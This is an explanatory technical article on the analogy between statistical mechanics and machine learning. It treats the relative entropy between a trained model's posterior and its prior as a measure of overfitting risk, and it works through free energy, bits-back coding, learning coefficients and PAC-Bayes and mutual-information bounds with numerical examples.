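# Thermodynamic analogies in machine learning: relative entropy between posterior and prior as a measure of overfitting risk

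## What do "energy", "entropy" and "free energy" mean for a trained model?

Statistical mechanics derives the laws of thermodynamics by counting the arrangements that the atoms of a body can take. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes connected this counting with information theory, and researchers in statistics and machine learning have since borrowed terms from thermodynamics. They use "energy" for a model's loss, which measures its errors on the training data, and "entropy" for the spread of the model over its possible settings. A free energy combines the two. *THERML* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) builds a framework for learning on this analogy.

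This work repeatedly uses the relative entropy between the distribution of a model's parameters after training and a distribution chosen without looking at the training data. Alemi and Fischer propose it as a measure of a model's risk of overfitting.

### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, written w. Training changes w to lower the loss on n training examples. Users care about the loss on new examples from the same source, which nobody can compute exactly because nobody has all the examples. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data, and a model overfits when this gap is large. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) also averages the gap over training sets, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set.

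Suppose there are ten numbered lamps, and each lights up red or green with equal chance whenever someone presses its button. The training set is one press of each lamp. The model is a table with one colour per lamp, and training copies the ten observed colours into it. Its training error is zero, but on the next round of presses half the entries will be wrong on average, so the average gap between its error on new presses and its training error is 0.5. A model that predicts red for every lamp does no better on new presses, but its training error is also 0.5 on average, so its average gap is zero.

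### Prior, posterior and relative entropy

Engineers usually start training a neural network from random weights. The distribution of those starting weights is one example of a prior, q(w). If someone trained the network a thousand times on the same data, each time from new random weights, the finished weights would be a thousand samples from another distribution, the posterior p(w|data). Alemi and Fischer describe training as a process that transforms a prior into a posterior.

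The words "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics but are used more loosely here. Any distribution chosen independently of the training data can serve as the prior, and any training procedure yields a posterior. Bayes' rule need not connect the two, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes. For the lamps, a natural prior fills the table with ten fair coin flips, so each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tables has the same probability. After training, the posterior puts all its probability on one table.

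Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average log-ratio of the two, with the average taken under the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

For continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the prior is a fair coin and the posterior is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the relative entropy is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the coins gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes relative entropy as the inefficiency of assuming that the weights follow the prior when they follow the posterior.

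Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. This is because log x never exceeds x − 1, so the average of log(q/p) under p is at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero. Relative entropy has no upper limit, and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) defines it as infinite if the posterior puts probability where the prior puts none. For the lamp table, relative entropy is log 1,024, or 6.93 nats.

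The number depends on the choice of prior q. Mutual information removes this choice by using the average posterior over all possible training sets as the prior. The relative entropy to this prior, averaged over training sets, is the mutual information between data and weights, or how much the trained weights reveal about the training set. According to *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021), this is the relative entropy to the best prior that does not depend on the data. In the lamp example, every table is an equally likely result of training, so the average posterior is the coin-flip prior and the mutual information is again 6.93 nats.

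### The physical originals

A cup of water in a room keeps exchanging small amounts of energy with the air. Its temperature is steady, but its energy fluctuates, because the molecules can arrange themselves in an enormous number of ways, each with its own energy. Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 7*, of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics, derives the probability of each arrangement from the surroundings, or heat bath. Whatever energy the body holds, the bath lacks. The number of arrangements open to the bath shrinks by a constant factor for each unit of energy it gives up, and the temperature T fixes that factor. A state k of the body with energy E_k therefore has probability

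$$P_k=\frac{e^{-E_k/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k e^{-E_k/T},$$

in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. This is the Gibbs distribution, also called the Boltzmann distribution, and the normalising constant Z is the partition function. A hydrogen molecule shows how sharp the exponential can be. The first step up in its vibration costs an energy equivalent to about 6,300 kelvin, so at a room temperature of 300 kelvin the factor is e⁻²¹, and only about one molecule in a billion vibrates above its lowest state.

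Entropy, H = −Σ P_k log P_k, measures how widely the probability spreads over states. The free energy is average energy minus temperature times entropy. At a given temperature, the Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy of any distribution over the same states, equal to −T log Z. *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* (2018) describes the minimisation as accepting somewhat higher energy in exchange for more entropy, because a large cluster of fairly good states can outweigh a single best one.

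### The free energy of a model

To carry this over, let each setting of the weights be a state and let its energy E(w) be its loss on the training data. The free energy of a posterior p is its average energy plus temperature times its relative entropy to the prior:

$$F(p)=\langle E(w)\rangle_p+T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

The angle brackets denote an average under p. Temperature sets how much a posterior must lower the training loss to offset one more nat of relative entropy to the prior.

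Which posterior makes F smallest? Reweight the prior by the exponential of minus energy over temperature, and normalise:

$$g(w)=\frac{q(w)\,e^{-E(w)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_w q(w)\,e^{-E(w)/T}.$$

This g is the Gibbs distribution for the model, and its partition function Z is an average over the prior. Taking logarithms gives log(p/g) = log(p/q) + E/T + log Z. Average both sides under p and multiply by T, and the left side becomes T KL(p‖g), while the right side becomes F(p) + T log Z. Hence

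$$F(p)=-T\log Z+T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,g).$$

The first term, −T log Z, does not depend on p. The second, T times the relative entropy of p to g, is never negative and is zero only when p = g. So the Gibbs distribution g is the unique minimiser, with free energy −T log Z, and any other posterior's free energy is higher by exactly the second term. Alquier derives the same minimiser from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, and uses it to find the posterior with the best guarantee on new data.

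To illustrate the trade-off with the lamps, let the energy be the number of wrong entries in the table and set T = 1. Under the Gibbs distribution, each entry is then wrong independently with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

| Posterior | Average energy | Relative entropy (nats) | Free energy at T = 1 | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| The copied table | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0.50 |
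| The Gibbs distribution | 2.69 | 1.11 | 3.80 | 0.23 |

The copied table remains the single most probable table under the Gibbs distribution, at about 4%, but the 45 tables with exactly two wrong entries together have about 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 gives relative entropy less weight, so the free energy of the copied table falls to 0.69 and the Gibbs distribution concentrates almost entirely on that table. At very high temperature, the Gibbs distribution stays close to the prior.

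The derivation also holds when w is not the weights of a model. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies it to altered inputs that would change a model's answer, with a prior that favours natural changes. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (Balsubramani, 2025) finds the same identity between excess free energy and relative entropy for distributions over data.

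### Bayes' rule, and what counts as temperature

Many models assign a probability p(x|w) to each example x. For them the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, minus the logarithm of that probability. Take as energy the total over all n training examples, E(w) = −Σ log p(xᵢ|w), and set T = 1. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the Gibbs distribution becomes

$$g(w)=\frac{q(w)\,\prod_i p(x_i\mid w)}{Z},$$

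which is Bayes' rule. Z is now the probability that the model and its prior together gave to the training data, which statisticians call the evidence. *Free Energy Minimization* (2020) accordingly treats Bayesian inference as one case of a larger family, in which the loss and the temperature are free choices.

Bayes' rule alone does not prevent overfitting. The Gibbs distribution for the lamps at T = 1 is also the exact Bayesian posterior for someone who believes that each lamp has a favourite colour and shows it 73% of the time. The gap of 0.23 arises because this belief is false: the lamps have no favourites.

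The value of the temperature T depends on how energy is defined. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) defines energy as the average loss per example, so the number of examples n is the inverse temperature. In this reading, a small dataset has a high temperature, because many parameter values are consistent with it, and a large dataset has a low one. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) defines energy as the total loss, so ordinary Bayesian inference has T = 1 for any dataset size. The two conventions describe the same posterior. With 50,000 examples, T = 1 on the total loss is equivalent to T = 1/50,000 on the average loss.

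Temperature has a different meaning in work on stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that several studies set temperature proportional to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) divided by the batch size. This temperature describes the noise in training, and whether it also acts as T in the free energy is an empirical question.

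### Entropy with the opposite sign

The physical free energy subtracts entropy, and the free energy of a model adds relative entropy. The two agree once the prior is uniform. If q gives each of M settings the probability 1/M, the definition of relative entropy reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\log M-H(p).$$

Relative entropy is then the constant log M minus ordinary entropy. Before training, the lamp table has an ordinary entropy of 6.93 nats and a relative entropy of zero. After training, its ordinary entropy is zero and its relative entropy is 6.93 nats. Substituting the formula into F gives the physicist's ⟨E⟩ − T H plus the constant T log M, which doesn't change where the minimum is.

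The sign is easy to get wrong because Alemi and Fischer write S for relative entropy and call it "entropy" for short. Their S is large when the posterior is narrow or far from the prior, whereas entropy in physics is large when a distribution is broad. Relative entropy is also safer to use for continuous weights because it doesn't depend on their units. Expressing every weight in units ten times smaller adds log 10 per weight to the ordinary entropy, but it changes p and q by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

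| Physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| State of the body | One setting of the weights, w |
| Energy of a state | Training loss E(w), often the total negative log-likelihood |
| Density of states (how many states lie at each energy) | Prior q(w) |
| Temperature of the heat bath | Weight T on relative entropy against loss |
| Gibbs distribution | Prior reweighted by exp(−E/T); the Bayesian posterior when T = 1 and E is the total negative log-likelihood |
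| Partition function Z | Prior average of exp(−E/T); the evidence in the Bayesian case |
| Entropy H | Minus the relative entropy to the prior, up to a constant, if the prior is uniform |
| Free energy, ⟨E⟩ − T H | Average loss plus T times relative entropy to the prior |

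## What does the relative entropy between posterior and prior count?

Relative entropy can be read as the length of a message. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, calculated the length of the message needed to send a trained network's weights to someone who knows only the prior. If the sender deliberately adds noise to the weights, this length is exactly the relative entropy between posterior and prior.

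### Bits-back coding

In this set-up, the sender has the inputs and correct outputs of the training examples, and the receiver has only the inputs. The sender trains a network whose design both know, then sends its weights, followed by its error on every example. The receiver adds the errors to the network's predictions to recover each correct output exactly.

If two people agree on a probability distribution, then by Shannon's coding theorem an outcome of probability P takes −log P nats to send. When both expect the errors to follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), the message length for the errors is the squared error, the usual training loss, up to a scale factor and a constant. A more complex network shortens the message for the errors but lengthens the message for its weights. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the smallest total length.

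A weight is a real number, so the sender must round it to a grid with a fine spacing t. The prior gives the rounded value a probability of about t·q(w), and sending it takes −log t − log q(w) nats. With the same grid for every weight and a Gaussian prior, minimising the total message length amounts to weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", because a network often works just as well when some of its weights are very imprecise.

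They therefore gave each weight a posterior distribution, which can be wide where precision matters little. The transmission has four steps:

1. The sender draws a precise value w from the posterior, using a string of random bits to make the draw.
2. The sender transmits w with the code based on the prior, at a cost of −log t − log q(w).
3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights, so the receiver now has all the training outputs.
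4. The receiver runs the same training procedure on the same data and obtains the same posterior. Knowing both the posterior and the value drawn from it, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

The random bits can carry useful information, such as part of another encrypted message that the sender had to transmit anyway. Their number, −log t − log p(w|data), is therefore subtracted from the weight's code length. The grid spacing t cancels, leaving a net length of log p(w|data) − log q(w). Its average under the posterior is KL(posterior ‖ prior).

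For example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the grid spacing is 0.001. The weight then takes 7.96 nats to send on average and the receiver recovers 6.02 nats, so the net length is 1.93 nats. A grid a thousand times finer adds 6.91 nats to both amounts and leaves the net length unchanged. If the network tolerates a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the net length is only 0.44 nats. Noisy weights have a smaller net length, but they make the errors larger, and larger errors take more nats to send. If a weight has no noise, the receiver recovers nothing, and the net length grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

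According to Honkela and Valpola (2004), Wallace introduced the scheme in 1990, and the name "bits-back" comes from Hinton and van Camp. They also show that the posterior from Bayes' rule gives the shortest message. The total message length is then minus the logarithm of the evidence, the shortest that Shannon's theorem allows.

### When should a network generalise?

Hinton and van Camp claimed that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs of its training examples. The table of lamp colours does not meet this condition. It only stores the ten observed colours, so its weights contain log 1,024 nats, or ten bits, the same amount as the colours.

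They tested the method on one task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 numbers describing each. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. They measured its squared error on 420 other molecules, relative to the error from always guessing the average. With noise-free weights and no penalty, the relative error was 0.967, so the network had learned almost nothing useful. Penalizing the information in the weights reduced the relative error to 0.286, compared with 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay.

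This is weak support for the method as a whole. The network with the lowest total description length had nearly equal weights almost throughout and a relative error of about 1.0, which the two researchers called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of applying it. They reached the better network by starting with a small penalty for the weights and raising it gradually. They also fitted the prior to the data during training and ignored the bits needed to transmit it, so their count was not strictly a relative entropy to a fixed prior. The useless network still fits the narrower claim about overfitting, because a network that always predicts the average has a small generalisation gap even though its predictions are poor.

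### The same sum as a free energy

Hinton and Zemel (1993), in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, showed that the bits-back sum has the same form as free energy in physics. They studied networks that compress each input into a short code, and defined the energy of a code as the number of bits needed to send it plus the number needed to correct the reconstruction. If two codes have the same energy, the sender can choose between them with a random bit that the receiver recovers, which saves one bit. In general, the saving is the entropy of the distribution over codes, so the net message length is the average energy minus this entropy, which is the free energy at temperature 1.

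The argument carries over to weights. The energy of a setting w is now −log q(w) for the weights plus E(w), the training loss, for the errors. Subtracting the entropy of the posterior gives

$$\langle E(w)-\log q(w)\rangle_p-H(p)=\langle E(w)\rangle_p+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q),$$

the free energy of a model at T = 1. Ordinary entropy enters with its physical sign, as the refund, and the prior supplies the rest of the relative entropy.

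### What was learned, and what the prior got wrong

A poor prior lengthens the message needed to send the weights, even if the weights contain little information about the particular training set. Averaging the relative entropy over training sets separates the effect of the prior from the information about the training set.

Write p̄(w) for the average posterior over all possible training sets. Multiplying and dividing by p̄ inside the logarithm gives

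$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p(w\mid \text{data})}{q(w)}=\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p(w\mid \text{data})}{\bar p(w)}+\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\bar p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where the average runs over training sets and over the weights that training then produces. The left side is the average relative entropy to the prior. The first term on the right is the mutual information between data and weights. In the second term the data no longer appear, and the weights, averaged over training sets, follow p̄, so it equals KL(p̄‖q). This is the prior mismatch. Hence

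$$\text{average relative entropy}=\text{mutual information}+\text{prior mismatch}.$$

Neither term can be negative, so the average relative entropy is never less than the mutual information. Xu and Raginsky (2017) used this bound in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. They wanted a training procedure that keeps both the loss and the mutual information low, but computing the mutual information requires the unknown data distribution. They therefore replaced the mutual information with the relative entropy to an arbitrary prior, and the best procedure for this new objective is the Gibbs distribution.

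In the lamp example, all 6.93 nats of average relative entropy are mutual information under the coin-flip prior. If the prior instead gives each entry of the table a 90% chance of red, the average relative entropy rises to 12.04 nats, and the additional 5.11 nats are mismatch. The copied table and its generalisation gap of 0.5 stay the same.

### A worked example: estimating a mean

Suppose someone draws n = 100 observations from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner knows the variance but not the mean, and starts from a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with variance s². Here the only parameter w is the estimate of the mean. Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior with variance v and centre c, where

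$$v=\frac{1}{n+1/s^2},\qquad c=n\,v\,\bar x,$$

and x̄ is the average of the observations. With s² = 1, v is 1/101, or 0.0099, and c is x̄ shrunk by about 1% towards zero.

The relative entropy between this posterior and the prior is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{s^2}{v}+\frac{v+c^2}{s^2}-1\right].$$

Across datasets, x̄ has variance 1/n, so c² averages n·v², or 0.0098. The average relative entropy is therefore ½(4.615 + 0.020 − 1) = 1.82 nats.

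The centre of the posterior varies from one dataset to another with variance 0.0098, and each posterior has variance 0.0099 around its centre. The average posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on 0 with variance 0.0197, which agrees with a formula in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2021). The mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of this variance to that of a single posterior, ½ log(0.0197/0.0099) = 0.34 nats. The mismatch is the relative entropy between the average posterior and the prior, ½(3.927 + 0.020 − 1) = 1.47 nats.

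With squared error as the loss, the learner overfits by the average difference between its error on a new observation and its mean error on the old ones. The squared terms cancel on average, leaving twice the covariance between x̄ and the estimate, which is 2v, or 0.0198.

The table repeats the calculation for other priors and for a larger sample. Its entries are rounded separately.

| Observations | Prior centre | Prior variance | Average relative entropy (nats) | Mutual information | Prior mismatch | Gap in squared error |
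|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.34 | 1.47 | 0.0198 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 8.71 | 0.35 | 8.36 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 50.83 | 0.34 | 50.49 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 4.11 | 0.35 | 3.76 | 0.0002 |

Relative entropy depends on the choice of prior as well as on what the learner took from the data, so a large value may only mean that the prior was vague or badly placed. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 1,000,000 makes the relative entropy almost five times as large, but the gap only moves from 0.0198 to 0.0200. Moving the centre of the prior to 10 adds 49 nats and leaves the gap unchanged, because it shifts every estimate by the same amount.

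A small relative entropy is more informative than a large one. The prior with variance 0.0001 holds the estimate so close to 0 that the data can barely move it, so both the relative entropy and the gap are tiny. The estimate is accurate here only because the true mean is at the prior's centre.

Part of the mismatch comes from harmless learning. A prior with variance 1,000,000 allows means in the thousands, and almost any sample of 100 observations would have shown that the mean is close to 0. The nats gained by learning this describe the source of the data, whereas the 0.35 nats of mutual information describe chance features of one sample.

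The split also depends on what varies between training sets. In the table, the true mean is always 0. If each training set of 100 observations instead has its own true mean, drawn from the prior with variance 1, the average posterior equals the prior and the mismatch is zero. The average relative entropy is then 2.31 nats, all of it mutual information, because the weights now contain information about the true mean as well as the sampling noise.

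### Why the count grows with the logarithm of n

Increasing the number of observations n in the example from 100 to 10,000 raises the relative entropy from 1.82 to 4.11 nats, an increase of about ½ log 100, while the gap falls a hundredfold. Theorems that bound the gap using relative entropy divide the relative entropy by n, so the bound still shrinks because relative entropy grows much more slowly than n.

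The relative entropy grows because more data fix the parameters more precisely. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains this for regular models, in which different parameter values always give different predictions and the expected loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. After n examples, the posterior occupies a ball around the best parameters with a radius of about 1/√n. With d parameters, the ball contains a share of the prior proportional to n^(−d/2). The relative entropy is minus the logarithm of that share, which is (d/2) log n plus a constant, so each parameter adds (1/2) log n.

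Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, found the same growth by comparing the true distribution of n observations with the distribution that a Bayesian model and its prior predict. The relative entropy between these two distributions is (d/2) log n plus a constant. It equals the relative entropy between posterior and prior plus the difference in training loss between the posterior and the truth. That difference stays bounded, so the logarithm comes from the relative entropy between posterior and prior. In the worked example with 100 observations, the relative entropy between the two data distributions is 1.81 nats, and the relative entropy between posterior and prior is 1.82 nats.

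In the table, the mutual information stays near ½ log 2 however large n becomes, because the posterior's width and the variation of its centre across datasets shrink at the same rate. The logarithm comes entirely from the mismatch. Khribch and Alquier (2024), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, identify the mismatch as the source of the logarithm for any fixed prior in regular problems of this kind. Using the average posterior as the prior would remove the mismatch, but computing it requires knowing the distribution that generated the data.

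### Redundant parameters cost less

For large networks, the regular formula gives absurd numbers. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes, it gives half a million times log 50,000, or 5.4 million nats. That is almost fifty times the 115,000 nats that the labels can hold, so by Hinton and van Camp's criterion the network should have no chance of generalising. But the formula assumes a regular model and far more examples than parameters. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, lists neural networks among the many singular models, for which the formula fails.

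In a singular model, many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Levine's example has two parameters, a and b, between −1 and 1, and an expected loss of a²b². The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. For each model below, the prior is uniform and the posterior is spread evenly over the settings whose loss is at most 1/n. This threshold is roughly the precision that n examples can justify, because a difference of 1/n per example adds up to about one nat over the dataset. The relative entropy is then minus the logarithm of the share of the prior that these settings occupy.

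| Expected loss | Number of parameters | Relative entropy at n = 10,000 (nats) | Relative entropy at n = 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| a² + b² | 2 | 9.45 | 14.06 |
| a²b² | 2 | 2.88 | 4.84 |

The relative entropy for the model with the redundant parameter is about a third of that for the regular two-parameter model, and less than that for the one-parameter model. At n = 10,000, the arms of the cross contain 5.6% of the prior, compared with 1% for the one-parameter model and less than 0.01% for the regular two-parameter model.

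Watanabe's learning coefficient λ measures how fast this share shrinks. For a small tolerance ε on the loss, the share of the prior behaves like

$$c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1},$$

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. In regular models λ = d/2 and m = 1, which returns the earlier formula. For a²b², λ is ½ and m is 2, so the relative entropy grows a little more slowly than for one ordinary parameter. Levine notes that λ is smaller than d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or surface.

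Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, expressed this as a message length again. They proved that a sender can describe a singular model with an excess length of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded amount. Their code gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more of the parameter space, because specifying one of them takes less precision. This extends Hinton and van Camp's point about imprecise weights to whole families of settings with the same predictions.

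The number of parameters can therefore be a poor guide to the count. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) built an algorithm that computes λ exactly for models with two parameters. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as the number of layers grows. Exact values are seldom available for networks of practical size, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. The theory describes the Bayesian posterior, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

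## Why should a large relative entropy warn of overfitting?

Several theorems bound the generalisation gap by a quantity that grows with relative entropy and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. A model with a small relative entropy therefore cannot overfit much. A large relative entropy removes this guarantee, but the model may still do well on new data. Another theorem gives the exact gap, but only for Gibbs posteriors.

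### Overfitting needs dependence on the data

ℓ̂(w) is the average loss of the weights w on the n training examples, and ℓ(w) is their expected loss on a new example. If we choose w before seeing any data, ℓ̂(w) may be above or below ℓ(w) by chance, but on average it equals ℓ(w). Training picks w to make ℓ̂(w) low, so ℓ̂(w) tends to underestimate ℓ(w), as when training copies the observed colours into the lamp table.

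The gap therefore compares two ways of pairing weights with a dataset. The weights can come from training on that dataset, or from training on another dataset from the same source, which makes them independent of the dataset they are paired with. The gap is the average of ℓ̂(w) over independent pairs, which is the expected loss on new data, minus its average over trained pairs, which is the training loss.

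The mutual information between data and weights is the relative entropy of trained pairs, in which the weights were trained on the data, to independent pairs, in which the weights and data are drawn independently from their marginal distributions. If it is zero, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, so the average generalization gap is also zero.

### A bound from mutual information

Xu and Raginsky turned this into an inequality. They assume that the loss is σ-subgaussian, which means that for every w the loss on a random example satisfies

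$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(\text{loss}-\text{mean})}\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every number } t.$$

Large deviations from the mean are then no more common than for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets the condition with σ = ½. If the n examples are independent, their average loss meets it with σ/√n in place of σ.

The proof uses the variational formula for relative entropy. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f,

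$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)\ge\langle f\rangle_P-\log\langle e^{f}\rangle_Q.$$

This restates the fact that no distribution has a lower free energy than the Gibbs distribution, with −f as the energy, Q as the prior and T = 1. Now let P be the distribution of trained pairs, Q the distribution of independent pairs, and f = t(ℓ(w) − ℓ̂(w)). The left side is the mutual information I. The first term on the right is t times the expected gap. Under Q the data are fresh, so f averages zero for every w, and the subgaussian condition limits the last term to t²σ²/2n. Hence

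$$I\ge t\cdot\text{gap}-\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The right side is largest at t = n·gap/σ², where it equals n·gap²/2σ². Rearranging gives the Xu–Raginsky bound:

$$|\text{expected gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I}{n}}.$$

For the copied lamp table, σ = ½, n = 10 and I = 6.93 nats, so the bound is 0.59 and the actual gap is 0.50. For the Gibbs distribution at T = 1, I is 1.11 nats, the bound is 0.236 and the gap is 0.231. The ten presses can come from ten different lamps because the proof only requires them to be independent.

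The average relative entropy to any fixed prior is never less than the mutual information, so it can replace I in the bound, though the bound then becomes weaker. If each lamp instead has a favourite colour and shows it 90% of the time, the copied table errs on 18% of new presses, so its gap is 0.18. Its relative entropy to the coin-flip prior is still 6.93 nats, which gives the same bound of 0.59. The mutual information falls to 3.25 nats because the colours are more predictable, and it gives a bound of 0.40.

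Daniel Russo and James Zou had earlier proved a version for a finite set of models. They measured the information between the chosen model and the list of every model's training loss, which is never more than the information between the model and the full dataset, so their bound is at least as tight. Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite sets of models and argued that their own measure, which uses the full dataset, is often much easier to evaluate. Simeone and Romano (2025) report in their review, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, that I grows only like log n for some forms of stochastic gradient descent. In those cases, the bound tends to zero as the dataset grows.

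Because of its square root, the bound can be much larger than the actual gap, and it does not cover every loss. In the Gaussian-mean example, squared error is not subgaussian for all w, so the theorem does not apply. If the learner reports the sample mean without noise, the mutual information is infinite although the gap is only 2/n. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) avoids the infinity by using the information between the weights and each single example, which is about 0.005 nats per example with 100 observations.

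### A guarantee for one training set

The Xu–Raginsky bound concerns the gap averaged over all training sets, and a user has only one. Xu and Raginsky also bounded the chance of a large gap, but the number of examples their result requires grows with I/δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, each nat of information adds 20 to I/δ.

David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in 1999 (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Each bound involves the relative entropy, with respect to the prior, of the posterior that training produced from the particular dataset. The bounds depend on δ, the allowed probability of failure, only through a logarithm.

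The simplest case is a model that someone can write down in L bits, using a code fixed before seeing the data. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that ℓ(w) exceeds ℓ̂(w) by more than s to e^(−2ns²). There are 2^L possible models, so the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most 2^L·e^(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the 2^L models satisfies

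$$\ell(w)-\hat\ell(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{L\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The statement holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. The term L log 2 is the relative entropy between a posterior concentrated on one model and a uniform prior over all of them. It grows with the number of models, because with more candidates it is more likely that one fits the training data by luck.

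The table applies the formula to n = 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The last column uses a sharper version, which *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) credits to Andreas Maurer and Olivier Catoni. It caps the relative entropy between two coins, one with the training error rate as its chance of heads and one with the true error rate, by

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

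| Length of the model (bits) | Relative entropy (nats) | Largest gap, square-root bound | Largest error on new data if the training error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 0.025 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 69,315 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 200,000 | 138,629 | 1.07 | 0.90 |

At 200,000 bits of relative entropy, the square-root bound gives no information, because it exceeds 1 and a loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a generalization gap above 1. The bound reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example.

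No theorem of this kind could give a much tighter bound at that length. With ten classes, each label takes 3.32 bits, so 60,000 labels take about 199,000 bits, and a 200,000-bit model can store them all. If the labels were random, such a model could reach zero training error and still be wrong on 90% of new examples, which is the figure in the last column.

The table also shows that the square-root bound is much looser than the sharper version when the training error is low. For a 100-bit model with no training errors, the sharper version limits the error on new data to about 0.1%, while the square-root bound limits it to 2.5%.

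### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs distribution

Counting models works only for finite sets. For continuous weights and arbitrary posteriors, Alquier presents a bound from Catoni, a French mathematician. Let β be a positive number fixed in advance, and let the loss again lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every posterior p satisfies

$$\langle\ell(w)\rangle_p\le\langle\hat\ell(w)\rangle_p+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\log(1/\delta)}{\beta}+\frac{\beta}{8n}.$$

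The proof has four steps:

1. Fix w. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average of exp(β(ℓ(w) − ℓ̂(w))) over training sets is at most exp(β²/8n).
2. Average this over the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the data, the order of the two averages can be swapped. The average over training sets now comes last.
3. Apply the variational formula to the average over the prior. Its logarithm is at least β times the gap of p minus KL(p‖q), for every posterior p at once.
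4. Let X be the largest value of that expression over all posteriors, minus β²/8n. Steps 1 to 3 show that e^X averages at most 1, so by Markov's inequality X exceeds log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. Rearranging gives the bound.

The first step requires independent examples and a bounded loss. This form of the theorem therefore does not cover the negative log-likelihood used in Bayesian inference, which can be arbitrarily large. The second step requires choosing the prior before looking at the training data.

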